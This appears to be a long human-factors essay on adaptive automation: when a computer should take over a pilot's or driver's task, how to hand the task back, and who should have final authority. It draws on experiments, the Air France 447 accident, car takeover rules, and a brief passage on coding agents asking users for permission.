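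The computer assumed that the person would take that action, and chose a different one for itself.

In two experiments, the model's first stage predicted over 80% of actions correctly, and the whole model predicted nearly 85%. In a third, the computer worked in parallel with the person, and performance was significantly better when the computer used the model than when it didn't. But a computer that doesn't account for the person's actions is a weak baseline, and the experiment didn't compare prediction with asking the person.

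The second stage of the model could also fail, because it assumes that people do the best thing given what they have noticed. An overloaded person may notice a failure and then forget about it, or deal with a minor fault first because it is quick. The predictions might therefore be good on average but poor when the person most needs help that fits what they are doing.

Andes and Rouse conclude from Revesman and Greenstein's work that asking the operator is a waste of effort if the computer's predictions are perfect, but that the computer should always ask once they are wrong often enough. This seems right. Suppose, as an invented example, that answering the computer takes two seconds per action and that a wrong prediction wastes 20 seconds. The two methods then take the same time when 10% of predictions are wrong. A model that is right 85% of the time loses an average of three seconds per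 action, so asking is better. But if a wrong prediction wastes only 10 seconds, the same model loses 1.5 seconds per action and is better than asking.

Other models predict workload directly. Christopher Wickens's multiple-resource theory holds that people have separate pools of capacity, for example for seeing and hearing, or for words and spatial layouts. Two tasks interfere if they draw on the same pool and together need more than it holds, and the computer should then take over one of them. Suppose reading a map takes 6 of the pilot's 10 units of visual capacity and watching a sensor takes 5. The pilot can't do both well, but could combine either with listening to the radio. The theory is convenient as a trigger because a designer can work out these conflicts before the flight, and can also use it to choose which task the computer should take over.

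In Tim Shallice's model of attention, practised actions run more or less automatically, and conscious control is used for tasks that are new, dangerous or difficult. With enough training, people can also combine two demanding tasks under a single higher-level routine. A computer using this model would therefore let an expert keep a task that a computer using Wickens's model would take over because the sum was too high. Shallice's approach seems closer to a manual default, but the computer has to know how practised the pilot is at this exact combination of tasks, and the pilot could be left with too much to do if it gets this wrong.

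### How often an alarm is right

Suppose, in an invented case, that a detector checks a pilot's workload once a minute. The pilot is overloaded 10% of the time. The detector raises an alarm in 85% of the minutes when the pilot is overloaded, and also in 15% of the minutes when the pilot is coping. In 1,000 minutes:

- The pilot is overloaded for 100 minutes, and the detector raises an alarm in 85 of them.
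- The pilot is coping for 900 minutes, and the detector raises an alarm in 135 of them.

There are 220 alarms altogether, and 85 of them are right, which is about 39%. In symbols, if *b* is the share of time the pilot is overloaded, *h* the share of overload the detector catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

*bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The detector is correct in 850 of the 1,000 minutes, which isn't especially bad, and a researcher could fairly report an accuracy of 85%. But a detector that never raised an alarm would be correct in 900 of them. Accuracy is a poor measure of a trigger's usefulness when overload is uncommon, as it should be under a manual default.

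When overload is rarer, a larger share of a detector's alarms are false. Laboratory results make this easy to overlook because researchers often give people equal amounts of easy and hard work. Suppose a detector's alarms are right 85% of the time when people are overloaded half the time. If overload falls to 2% of the time, which might be more realistic for a long flight, only about 10% of the same detector's alarms are right.

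For 80% of alarms to be right when overload occurs 10% of the time, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 15% to about 2.4%. Waiting for two alarms in a row would help. If the detector's mistakes in successive minutes were independent, the false-alarm rate would drop to 2.25% and 78% of the double alarms would be right, though the detector would catch 72% of overload. But the mistakes probably aren't independent, because a pilot whose heart is racing in a hot cockpit will still be hot a minute later. Waiting also delays help, and two minutes is far too long in a pop-up attack.

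### Combining triggers

A better way to reduce false alarms may be to use the detector only when overload is likely. Suppose the same pilot spends 100 of the 1,000 minutes in climbs and other demanding events, and is overloaded for 60 of those 100. The other 40 minutes of overload are scattered over the rest of the flight. The designer can have the computer help whenever the detector raises an alarm, during every demanding event, only when an alarm and a demanding event coincide, or when either occurs.

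| The computer helps during | Overloaded minutes with help (out of 100) | Coping minutes with help (out of 900) | Share of help that was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 85 | 135 | 39% |
| Any demanding event | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| An alarm during a demanding event | 51 | 6 | 89% |
| An alarm or a demanding event | 94 | 169 | 36% |

The event alone does better than the detector alone on the last measure, and it needs no sensors. Requiring both signs eliminates nearly all unnecessary help, but leaves the pilot without help in 49 of the 100 overloaded minutes, including all those that nobody anticipated. Helping on either sign leaves very little overload without help, but interrupts the pilot most often. To choose among these, a designer has to decide how much worse it is to leave an overloaded pilot alone than to interrupt one who is coping. It may be much worse in combat, but probably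 isn't on a routine patrol.

Parasuraman and colleagues thought such hybrids might combine the benefits of the separate methods. Frame and colleagues designed one for image analysts who watch several video feeds while sorting radar pictures. Their program, the Autonomous Manager, moves tasks between analyst and computer according to performance on each task and physiological signs of the analyst's workload. In 10,000 simulated runs, performance was better with the program than with an analyst working alone. The researchers then changed the abilities of the simulated analyst and computer one, three or six times during the runs, and the average improvement differed by less than one percentage point.

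This is encouraging for the rule that allocates the tasks, but it isn't evidence about detection, because there was no real analyst to monitor. Some of the simulations fixed workload and fatigue in advance at one of two levels. A real system would have to estimate them from noisy signals and would sometimes get them wrong.

### Interrupting someone who was coping

In the invented case, the detector raises about eight false alarms an hour and only five correct ones. Suppose each alarm makes the computer take over identifying vehicles. When the alarm is false, the computer starts an identification that the pilot was already partway through and coping with. The pilot has to notice the change, find out what the computer has done, and decide whether to take the job back. If this takes 20 seconds, false alarms use up nearly three minutes of the pilot's attention every hour without helping.

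False alarms also weaken the manual default. If the detector's mistakes are independent, a pilot who copes well for ten minutes has an 80% chance of losing the task to the computer at least once. A pilot who tires of taking it back will end up with static automation without ever having been overloaded. Others may get annoyed and switch off the aid, which leaves them without help when they are overloaded.

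The harm depends on the form of help. Bennett warns that a badly designed adaptive display may remove information the person currently needs, as a clutter filter could. A flashing light that offers help takes only a glance. It therefore makes sense to match the form of help to the reliability of the trigger. An alarm that is right 39% of the time might justify an offer, but taking over a task without asking needs an alarm with accuracy closer to the 89% in the table, unless a missed overload would be disastrous.

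Physiological triggers could make a false alarm last longer. An unexpected takeover may startle or irritate the pilot, and the detector may classify the faster heartbeat as more overload. The computer could then keep helping because of a reaction it caused.

False alarms are also hard to identify afterwards. When the computer helps an operator who was coping, performance usually stays good, so the record looks the same as when help prevented a failure. A designer can estimate how often each happens by having the computer withhold help after randomly chosen alarms in a simulator and counting how often the operator manages without it.

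## Handing a task back to the human

The computer's help has to end at some point, whatever triggered it. In the gust example, the computer was still identifying vehicles after the air had turned calm and the pilot had plenty of spare capacity. A designer has to decide whether the human or the computer ends the help, and what happens if the other isn't ready.

### Four kinds of handback

A pilot can take a task back by pressing a button or starting to do it. The computer can offer the task back and keep doing it until the pilot accepts. It can also return the task whether or not the pilot agrees, either after a set time, such as ten minutes, or when some condition is met. Finally, it can drop the task because a sensor has failed or the situation is beyond its abilities.

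| Handback | Who decides when it happens | If the pilot doesn't notice | Under the First Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot takes the task | The pilot | Doesn't arise, since the pilot acted | Allowed |
| The computer offers it | The pilot, after a prompt | The computer carries on | Allowed |
| The computer returns it on schedule | The designer, in advance | Nobody does the task | Forbidden |
| The computer drops it | Nobody | Nobody does the task | Not covered, because no one intends it |

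An offer with a deadline is harder to classify. If the computer asks the pilot to take over and then stops after ten seconds whether or not the pilot responds, the offer is really a warning that the computer is about to drop the task. A pilot who misses the message is much better off if the computer does something safe when the time runs out. The display might show the same words in both cases, so an assessor has to check what the computer does when the pilot doesn't respond.

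A schedule the pilot agreed to before the flight is also a borderline case. The pilot consented, as with the defensive computer in the pop-up attack, but that consent doesn't help a pilot who has lost track of time and doesn't realize the ten minutes are over.

### The case for returning tasks unasked

The First Law relies on people to take tasks back, and they might not do it. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* argues for a computer that reduces its help when things become quieter, to keep the person's workload within a suitable range. Too little work can be as disastrous as too much, because the person's attention slips and they lose track of the situation.

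There is also some evidence that people decide badly about switching when it matters most. Harris, Hancock and Arthur, in the Navy volume edited by Morrison, describe an experiment where people could turn on automation if they wanted it. In the first period when it was available, those who were managing their simulated fuel worst used the automation most, which is sensible. By the second period the participants were tired, and those who were managing badly seldom used it. Although this experiment concerned turning automation on, a person too tired to do that may well also be too tired to turn it off.

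The strongest argument for scheduled returns is that people get worse at detecting malfunctions when a computer does the monitoring. In one experiment in Morrison's volume, people without pilot training steered and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions. The computer sometimes missed one, and the participants had to catch it. They had detected over 75% of malfunctions when they did everything by hand, but they caught only about 32% of the ones the computer missed. The decline was apparent after about 20 minutes. Eight experienced pilots showed a smaller decline, from about 70% to about 55%.

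### The ten-minute experiment

If watching a computer dulls people's attention, doing the job by hand for a while might restore it. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this with the same three tasks over three 30-minute sessions. The computer monitored the engine gauges and the participants backed it up. In one group, everyone got the gauges back for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, and then the computer took over again. In another group, only people whose monitoring had so far fallen short of a criterion got them back. A control group never did.

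All the groups detected few of the computer's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual control, both groups that had received the gauges detected significantly more.

Morrison's volume gives figures for what was probably the same experiment, or an earlier run of it. Eighteen people took part, six in each group if the groups were equal. They detected about 35% of failures before the manual period, and the two groups that had one detected about 62% afterwards. A companion paper reports that in the first ten minutes after the computer resumed the task, these two groups detected about 60% of failures and the control group about 30%, with the gap narrowing after that. Pilots also benefited from a manual period.

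Both ways of deciding who should get the gauges back worked equally well, but this is weak evidence about which is better. The criterion was detecting 57% of malfunctions, according to the companion paper. People detected around 35% on average, so most probably fell below the criterion and the two groups received nearly the same treatment.

It is also unclear why the manual spell worked. Ten minutes of watching the gauges without the automation may have made people better at spotting malfunctions, or reminded them that malfunctions happen. It may also have broken the monotony, since the control group had no change throughout the experiment. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could give another group a ten-minute change in one of the other tasks. If that worked as well, a designer could keep people alert without handing the engine task back to them.

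The benefit faded, so the researchers returned the gauges to the human twice, midway through the second and third sessions. Detection after the returns stayed better than it had been before the first one. They concluded that a designer could schedule more frequent returns when a higher level of monitoring is required.

### How much depends on the carry-over

Some arithmetic shows what has to be true for such a schedule to be worth having. Suppose failures come at a steady rate, people catch 75% of them by hand, and they catch 35% while backing up the computer. Take the last 50 minutes of the experiment, of which ten are manual and 40 automated. If people catch 62% in those 40 minutes, the average is

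(10 × 75 + 40 × 62) / 50 = 65%.

If the manual spell has no lasting effect and they go straight back to 35%, the average is

(10 × 75 + 40 × 35) / 50 = 43%.

The figure would be 35% if the computer never handed the task back. Nearly three quarters of the improvement comes from what people do after the computer has taken the task back. If that lasting effect isn't real, handing the task over disturbs everyone and gains only eight percentage points.

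Later attempts to find the carry-over have mostly failed. Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, ran 54 students through four 25-minute sessions. Half of them took back the monitoring for five minutes at a time, with about 20 minutes of automation in between. They detected more malfunctions and responded faster while monitoring manually, but the improvement disappeared when the computer took over again. Five minutes may be too short to produce the effect that ten minutes does. The total amount of manual work can't explain the difference, since Jones's students did it for about a fifth of the time and the people in the 1996 experiment for a ninth.

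In *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013) gave the monitoring task back to four groups halfway through, but not to a fifth. With 60 participants, they found no significant effect of the return. They were mainly comparing two versions of the test software, and the group without a return probably had only a dozen people, so they could easily have missed a small effect. A jump from 35% to 62% would have been harder to miss. Mouloua co-wrote both this study and the 1996 one, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the difference.

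More favourable evidence comes from where people look. Avril, Cegarra and colleagues had people do three tasks for 90 minutes, one of them automated, with or without planned manual spells. With no manual spells, people whose automation was perfectly reliable looked at it less and less, and people whose automation never worked looked at it more and more. Planned spells of manual work greatly reduced both trends. The first of these reductions is what a designer would hope for. The second is more awkward, because watching a useless machine more closely is the right response to it, and the manual spells seem to have weakened that too. (Looking at a gauge is also not the same as noticing that it's wrong.)

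On balance, people monitor a task better while they are doing it themselves, but the evidence that they keep monitoring it better after the computer takes it back is weak. A designer who wants to rely on this lasting benefit should test for it on the actual task, with manual periods as long as those planned for real use.

### Must the computer insist?

Even if periods of manual control work, the computer may not have to impose them. Hilburn and colleagues, in Morrison's volume, compared three arrangements over nine ten-minute blocks. The first group got the monitoring task back in the fifth block regardless of performance. The second had to take it back if detection had dropped below 57%. The third had the same threshold but could override the return.

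In preliminary results, the monitoring benefits lasted several blocks, and none of the three arrangements had a clear advantage. Because the analysis was unfinished, this is only weak evidence that the arrangements don't differ. Still, the results don't support the view that the computer must be able to insist on handing a task back. If people mostly accept a task they could refuse, offering it gets the benefit and keeps within the First Law.

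However, the laboratory is a favorable setting for testing this. Volunteers in an experiment will probably accept a task when it is offered on screen. Someone eight hours into a shift might refuse every time, and the designer would again have to choose between keeping operators in practice and letting them refuse.

### The case against

A scheduled return may come at a bad moment. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn studied timing in a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's conference volume, *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999). Twenty-four pilots flew a 60-minute simulation in which steering was hard for the first 20 minutes, easy for the next 20 and hard again for the last 20, roughly like takeoff, cruise and landing. A computer monitored the engine display unless it had returned that task to the pilot.

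For one group of eight pilots, an automatic altitude hold did half of the steering in the two hard phases, and the researchers handed the engine display back to them for ten minutes in the middle of the easy phase. For a second group, the researchers reversed this, handing back the engine display in the hard phases and turning on the altitude hold in the easy one. They called this "clumsy" automation. A third group had neither change.

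The pilots whose help matched their workload did better than the others on all three tasks and reported less workload. They also caught more engine failures in the last 20 minutes, after the computer had resumed. The clumsy group did no better than the group with no adaptation.

This result is good evidence that bad timing can cancel the benefit of adaptive automation. It is weaker evidence about the effect of handing the task back, because the researchers always changed the return and the altitude hold together. In the last 20 minutes, the well-timed group had the altitude hold again, which left them more attention for the engines. Their better monitoring may be due as much to that as to the ten minutes of manual practice.

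Frequent switching may itself be a burden too. In another experiment, Hilburn and colleagues let people automate the steering for two minutes at a time, after which manual control returned automatically. In other sessions, the computer switched at times another participant had chosen, and an on-screen message announced each change. People switched between three and ten times in 20 minutes, and performance was worse with more switches, though this may be partly because people who were struggling called for help more often. Performance suffered slightly in both kinds of session, but less when people chose when to switch.

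Against this, an experiment by the same laboratory found no harm at a slower pace. Twenty-four people did all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, had one of them automated for ten, and then did all three by hand again. Their performance after the return was on average 3.75% better than in the first manual period. Ten minutes of automation evidently doesn't make people forget how to do a simple task. (It would be surprising if it did.)

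The more serious worry is that people lose their skills over months or years of automation, and the experiments don't address it. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies of adaptive automation and found a modest improvement in how people coped with failures and critical events. None of the studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Two had people do the task manually afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and static automation, and the other suggested a slight decline after adaptive automation, perhaps because the computer had handled the critical parts. It is plausible that regularly handing the task back preserves skill, but this hasn't been shown.

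In all these returns, the computer was also working properly and gave back an easy task, often with a warning, in a situation that the participants had trained for. But when a computer returns a task because it can't do it, something has usually gone wrong, and the person has to handle that problem as well as the task.

### Air France 447

The BEA, France's accident investigation agency, set out the sequence of causes of the Air France Flight 447 accident in its *Final Report* (2012). On 1 June 2009, the aircraft was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, the small tubes used to measure airspeed, and for a time the measured speeds disagreed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to "alternate law", a mode in which the computer gives the pilots less protection against dangerous manoeuvres. The crew did not connect the loss of airspeed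 information with the procedure for handling it. Their control inputs destabilized the flight path, and they were late to recognize that the aircraft had deviated from it.

AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) notes that the captain had left the cockpit before these events began, with two copilots at the controls. According to AeroSafety World (2012), the Airbus went from cruising at 35,000 feet to the surface of the Atlantic within four and a half minutes. All 216 passengers and 12 crew members died.

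One of the copilots took the controls almost as soon as the aircraft signalled that the autopilot had disconnected. Judged by takeover time, a common measure, this handback went very well. But the pilots did not understand the situation they had taken over. They had to work out which instruments to trust while flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude, which airline pilots seldom do.

McDaniel's busy fighter pilot may have only seconds to regain an understanding of the situation, whereas the crew of Flight 447 had minutes. Extra time helps people who are gathering the right information, but it doesn't do much for people who are acting on a misunderstanding.

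The accident also shows a gap in the argument from practice. The pilots took over a harder job than the autopilot had been doing, because the airspeed readings were unreliable and some of the protections had gone. Routine hand flying would have given them a better feel for the aircraft at that height, but it would not have let them practise for this failure. If a computer drops a task mostly under abnormal conditions, people have to practise the task under those conditions, which for an aircraft means using a simulator.

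One accident can't show how often such handbacks fail, and other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and flown on safely. Disconnecting the autopilot wasn't obviously wrong either, since a computer can't reliably determine the aircraft's speed from contradictory readings. But there may have been an option between flying normally and disconnecting. The pilots' own procedure relies on setting a known pitch and thrust, and a computer could in principle hold these steady for a short time while the crew found out what was wrong. The computer might hold the wrong values, which would be dangerous, but the pilots would begin with a stable aircraft.

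### Ten seconds in a car

Some cars can drive themselves under limited conditions while the driver does something else, as long as the driver takes over when asked. Engineers call this conditional automation. Designers expect that the computer will sometimes be unable to continue, so they have to plan for it.

Cummings and Ryan, in *Shared Authority Concerns in Automated Driving Applications*, argued early on that people would be bad at taking back control. In the studies they cite, highly automated driving lowered average speeds and improved the gaps between vehicles. But drivers paid less attention to the car, were more easily distracted, especially by their phones, and were slower to recognize critical situations and react to emergencies, which is when they would be needed most. Cummings and Ryan wanted such cars to remain experimental until independent tests with ordinary drivers had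 dealt with these problems.

UN Regulation No. 157, the international rule for automated lane-keeping systems, requires a fallback. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand, though it may begin sooner if there is a severe fault. The car slows to a stop in its lane with its hazard lights on, with a target deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared.

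At 120 km/h a car covers 33.3 metres a second, so in ten seconds it travels about 333 metres. Braking at 4 metres per second squared then takes another 8.3 seconds and

33.3² / (2 × 4) = 139 metres.

The car therefore travels about 470 metres between the first request and a standstill. At 60 km/h, the limit in the regulation's original version, the same calculation gives about 200 metres.

A car can seldom detect a problem 470 metres ahead, so a transition demand can usually give the driver ten seconds of warning only for difficulties known beforehand, such as the end of the stretch of road where the car may drive itself. The car has to handle sudden difficulties alone. If a lorry sheds its load 100 metres in front, the car must brake or steer by itself, because it would cover that distance while waiting for the driver to respond.

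Ten seconds is longer than drivers take on average in experiments, but it can be too short when nothing urgent is happening. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies put the average time to take over at a little under three seconds, or about 90 metres at 120 km/h. Many experiments use urgent situations, however, and people hurry when they can see a crash coming. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take over in non-urgent conditions, the times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

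The average response time is the wrong figure to design for. Suppose drivers take four seconds on average to take over, but one in twenty needs more than ten. If the car starts to slow down in its lane after ten seconds, it would do so in 50 of every 1,000 requests. Slowing down in a motorway lane is safer than continuing with nobody steering, but it isn't safe, and it would happen too often for a designer to treat it as a remote possibility.

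In a simulator study published in 2014, Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after resuming control. A car at 120 km/h travels over a kilometre in that time. As with Flight 447, a quick takeover shows that someone has accepted the task, but it is much weaker evidence of how well they will do it.

The transition demand is an offer in the terms used here, because the car keeps driving until the driver takes over or the car begins to stop. The demand fits the First Law, even though the driver is under considerable pressure to accept.

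### Software agents that stop and ask

A software agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that carries out a multi-step job by itself, such as finding and fixing a fault in a company's website. If it stops partway to ask the user for information or for permission to take a risky step, that is also a handback, though often of only one decision.

The agent can usually wait. A half-repaired program stays as it is until the user returns from lunch, so the computer can make an offer and leave it open, which no autopilot can do for long. The exceptions are jobs that affect something already in use. If an agent stops to ask a question after moving half of a shop's orders to a new database, the shop may not work for customers, so the agent should ask before it begins.

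*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) presents Anthropic's data on the use of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

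The first two findings fit together if experienced users have stopped approving every step and now watch for trouble. Such users take over a decision when they want it, without waiting for the computer to offer it. The monitoring experiments give reason to doubt that they do this at the right moments. Someone who lets an agent run and intends to step in if it goes wrong has the same job as the people who backed up the automated engine gauges.

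The agent's own questions don't have this weakness, because the agent brings them to the user. Their value depends on whether the agent can recognize when it needs help, which a count of questions doesn't measure. An agent that asks often may be asking about trivial things. It may also train users to agree without reading, so that they don't know what they have approved.

### What a sound handback needs

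The person first has to know that the task is coming. In 1972 the crew of Eastern Airlines Flight 401 were busy with a faulty warning light and didn't notice that the autopilot had disengaged. According to Cummings and Ryan, nothing warned them, and the aircraft slowly descended into the Everglades. A warning has to reach someone who is absorbed in something else, and come early enough for slow people as well as average ones. If a pilot needs two seconds to notice the message, six to find out which vehicles still have no label and two to begin work, the computer must be able to continue for at least ten seconds after the warning. If it can't, the designer shouldn't let the pilot's attention wander that far from the task.

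The pilot spends six of those ten seconds finding out the state of the task, and a designer can save the most time here. The pilot needs to know what the computer has finished, what it has left undone and why it is handing over. The display can show some of this all along. Ballas, Heitmeyer and Perez, whose work Morrison's volume summarizes, found that a return to manual control disrupted people less when the display let them act directly on the objects in the task, probably because they were already looking at the task in the form in which they would have to do it. An agent that asks "May I delete the old table?" should likewise say what is in the table and whether anyone else uses it.

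When the computer hands back a task, the person has to accept it in a way the computer can detect. When one pilot hands control to another, the first says so aloud and the second confirms it. A button press is a weaker confirmation, because people can press a button by reflex to silence an alarm. If the task is identifying vehicles, the computer could keep labeling them until the pilot enters a correct label, and treat that as acceptance, since labeling a vehicle twice does little harm. Steering needs a definite moment of transfer, because a pilot and a computer steering at the same time may work against each other. Even a clear acceptance doesn't prove that the person understands the situation, so the computer should keep displaying its information about the situation after the handover.

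Finally, the designer has to decide what happens if nobody accepts the task. The computer that identifies vehicles can keep a list of those it couldn't label, the car can stop, and the agent can wait. Steering an aircraft in flight can't be put off, so the best fallback may be to hold the aircraft steady for as long as the sensors allow. If even that is impossible, someone has to be ready to take over the whole time the computer has the task.

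## Deciding who has the last word

A pilot and a computer may both be able to do a task but disagree about what to do. Triggers and handbacks determine who acts first. Whoever has final authority can overrule the other afterwards, and in aviation that is traditionally the pilot.

In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) built a design philosophy for NASA on that answer. His first principle is that the human operator must be in command. To command, pilots must have an active role in the operation, which requires information. They must also be able to monitor the automation, so it has to behave predictably enough for them to notice when it goes wrong. Billings also wants the automation to monitor the pilots. It may warn them that they are making a mistake, but it should stop them only for a compelling reason.

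### Why the human should decide

Billings assumes that pilots will remain ultimately responsible for safety. US regulations give the pilot in command almost unlimited authority to meet that responsibility. Dekker, in *Human-centred automation for ATM*, recalls Billings making the same argument about air traffic controllers. If controllers will ultimately take the blame, they need full authority, because nobody can be responsible for something they don't fully control.

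This shows that authority and responsibility belong together, but not that the human must have both. A manufacturer could accept responsibility for its computer's decisions. The argument can also hurt the operator. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, point out that some accidents leave almost no time to decide. It may be unwise to blame the operator for such an accident just because they formally had full authority.

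Unforeseen situations provide a better argument. In 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart and disabled all the hydraulic systems that moved the aircraft's controls. The crew steered by varying the thrust of the other two engines and reached the runway at Sioux City, where 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing. Billings cites this accident as one designers had not predicted. He says people can pick out signals in noise, reason when they are uncertain, and adapt past experience to new problems. At a 1994 workshop, recorded in the Defence Research Agency's *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1995), Group Captain Miller of the Royal Air Force similarly argued that aircrew must be in command because computers can't match human ingenuity in unexpected situations.

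That is a good reason to keep someone on board who can take over when something unforeseen happens, but a much weaker reason to give that person the last word on a hazard that designers did foresee, such as flying into a hill. The argument also depends on how well computers cope with novelty, and Billings and Miller were judging the computers of the early 1990s.

The remaining argument is about acceptance. Aircrew at the 1994 workshop had no objection to an "electronic crewmember" provided it never surprised them and they were always in charge. This matters to designers because pilots can switch off automation they dislike, as they did with early autopilots that gave passengers a rough ride. But acceptance varies, and experimenters can measure it. Inagaki and Moray (1999) studied automation that could take over decisions when time was short, and found that people trusted it only when it was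 reliable.

### Authority that nobody can use

Someone has formal authority over a computer if the rules and the controls allow them to overrule it. They have practical power only if they can also notice what the computer is doing, understand it well enough to see when it is wrong, and stop it before it does damage.

The Piper Arrow, a light aircraft, had a device that automatically lowered the landing gear when power and airspeed were low, in case the pilot had forgotten. A pilot who wanted to fly slowly at altitude could overrule it, but only by continuously holding a bypass switch. Billings remarks that this was difficult when the pilot needed both hands to fly.

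In a worse case, at Nagoya in 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300-600R accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb, then decided to land anyway. As Inagaki describes it, the pilot knew that the autopilot was in its climbing mode but didn't use the right procedure to cancel it. When he pushed the nose down, the autopilot compensated as it would have for a gust, with a stronger command to climb, so he pushed harder. The plane crashed, killing 264 people. The pilot had the authority to overrule the autopilot at any time, but he was trying to do so with a control that didn't have that effect.

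Asking for a pilot's consent doesn't guarantee the pilot practical power either, because a pilot who approves everything without looking never exercises final authority. Billings favors "management by consent", in which the automation waits for approval before each new phase of the flight. The Airbus A320, for example, won't begin a programmed descent from cruising height until the pilot enables it. Billings thinks asking for consent keeps pilots involved, but he worries that consent will become perfunctory and admits that nobody yet knows how to prevent that.

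Some automation of the time didn't leave pilots even formal authority. Certain electronic engine controllers cut an engine to idle if it was turning too fast, whether or not the other engines were working, and the pilots couldn't turn this feature off. Billings calls such automation potentially "insubordinate".

### The rejected take-off

Inagaki finds the principle of human authority reasonable but doubts that it always holds. He doesn't think general arguments can settle the matter, and calls for models, simulations and experiments. His own model deals with an engine failure during the take-off run.

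Before each flight the crew works out a decision speed, called V1, from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot should stop. If it fails at V1 or above, the pilot should take off and come back to land. The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to recognize the alert, analyze the situation, decide, and pull back the throttles.

The model has four steps:

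1. A sensor sets off an engine-failure alert, which may be false.
2. The pilot interprets the situation and may get it wrong, because a burst tire or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure. The pilot may also be unable to say whether the alert is true, and hesitate.
3. A wrong decision has a cost, and so does a late one. The size of the cost depends on the situation.
4. Given that the alert has gone off, one multiplies each cost by its probability and adds up the results. This gives an expected loss with the pilot in authority and another with the computer in authority, and whoever has the smaller loss should decide.

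The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1, if the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, the choice depends on the circumstances. Inagaki concludes that this decision should be neither fully automatic nor always the pilot's, and that authority should pass from one to the other during the take-off run.

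Hesitation matters much more at high speed. Suppose, using invented figures, that an aircraft gains 2 metres per second every second, and slows by 3 metres per second every second once the pilot starts to brake. Hesitating for two seconds adds about 107 metres to the stopping distance at 30 metres per second, when most of the runway is still ahead, and about 240 metres at 70 metres per second. Near V1, the aircraft doesn't have that much runway to spare.

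The case for giving the computer the last word near V1 is therefore that it saves seconds, not that it has better judgment. If the sensor gives false alerts, a computer that acts on every alert will sometimes abandon a take-off at high speed for no reason, which is itself dangerous. If false alerts were common enough, the computer's advantage would presumably disappear.

Inagaki also considered what it would take to leave the pilot in authority throughout. A message such as "Engine failure" means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, and pilots sometimes make mistakes in working out which applies. He concluded that the display would have to say "Go" or "Abort" instead. But when he tested displays with Takae and Moray in 1999, better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as they were when authority could pass to the computer. (Even if they had, a computer that puts "Abort" on the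 screen has already done most of the deciding. A pilot with one second left is mainly carrying out its instruction.)

The best arrangement can also depend on what one measures. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated an emergency at a nuclear power plant in which someone had to shut off the flow of coolant through a pipe. They compared three kinds of automation: one that waits for approval, one that gives the operator a limited time to veto, and one that acts and then informs the operator. The version with the veto finished the job soonest on average, while the version that acted without asking put the least mental load on the operator.

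### The price of asking first

The same kind of calculation applies to any computer that detects a possible hazard and can either act at once or ask first. In an invented example, the hazard is real with probability *p*. Failing to act on a real hazard causes a loss of 100, and acting on a false one causes a loss of 5. If the computer asks for consent, the human acts in time on 60% of real hazards and wrongly agrees to act on 50% of false ones. The 60% measures the human's practical power. It could result, for instance, if the human notices 90% of the requests, understands 80% of those in time, and completes the action in five sixths of the remaining cases.

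If the computer acts without consent, it deals with every real hazard, so the only cost comes from false ones:

(1 − *p*) × 5.

If it asks, the expected cost is

*p* × 0.4 × 100 + (1 − *p*) × 0.5 × 5.

Acting without consent is therefore better when

*p* × 0.4 × 100 > (1 − *p*) × 0.5 × 5.

The left side is the harm from real hazards that the human doesn't deal with in time, and the right side is the harm from needless actions that the human prevents. At *p* = 0.05 the left side is 2.0 and the right side is about 2.4, so the computer should ask. At *p* = 0.10 they are 4.0 and 2.25, so it should act. The two sides are equal when *p* is 1/17, or about 6%.

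The computer could also announce an action and carry it out unless the human vetoes it. This helps if some people fail to answer in time. Suppose that 30% of requests get no answer, whether or not the hazard is real. People then refuse the action for 10% of real hazards and 20% of false ones. With a veto, only these refusals stop the computer, because it goes ahead when there is no answer.

| Chance that the hazard is real | Do nothing | Ask and wait | Act unless vetoed | Act without asking |
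|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| 5% | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 4.5 |

If the chance of a hazard is 2%, the computer should do nothing. At 5%, giving the person a veto is slightly better than asking first, and at 10% it is nearly as good as acting without asking. A designer who knows only that the chance is between 5% and 10% might well choose the veto, since it is close to the best option throughout that range. If the hazard is much more likely than that, the veto is well behind acting without asking, because people still veto the computer's action in 10% of real hazards.

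Whether the computer should ask before acting depends heavily on how well the human can tell real hazards from false ones. If the human acts on 90% of real hazards and agrees to only 10% of false ones, the computer should ask unless the hazard is more than 31% likely to be real. If the human agrees to every false hazard, asking prevents no needless action, and the human still fails to deal with some real hazards in time. This is the calculation behind Billings's worry about perfunctory consent.

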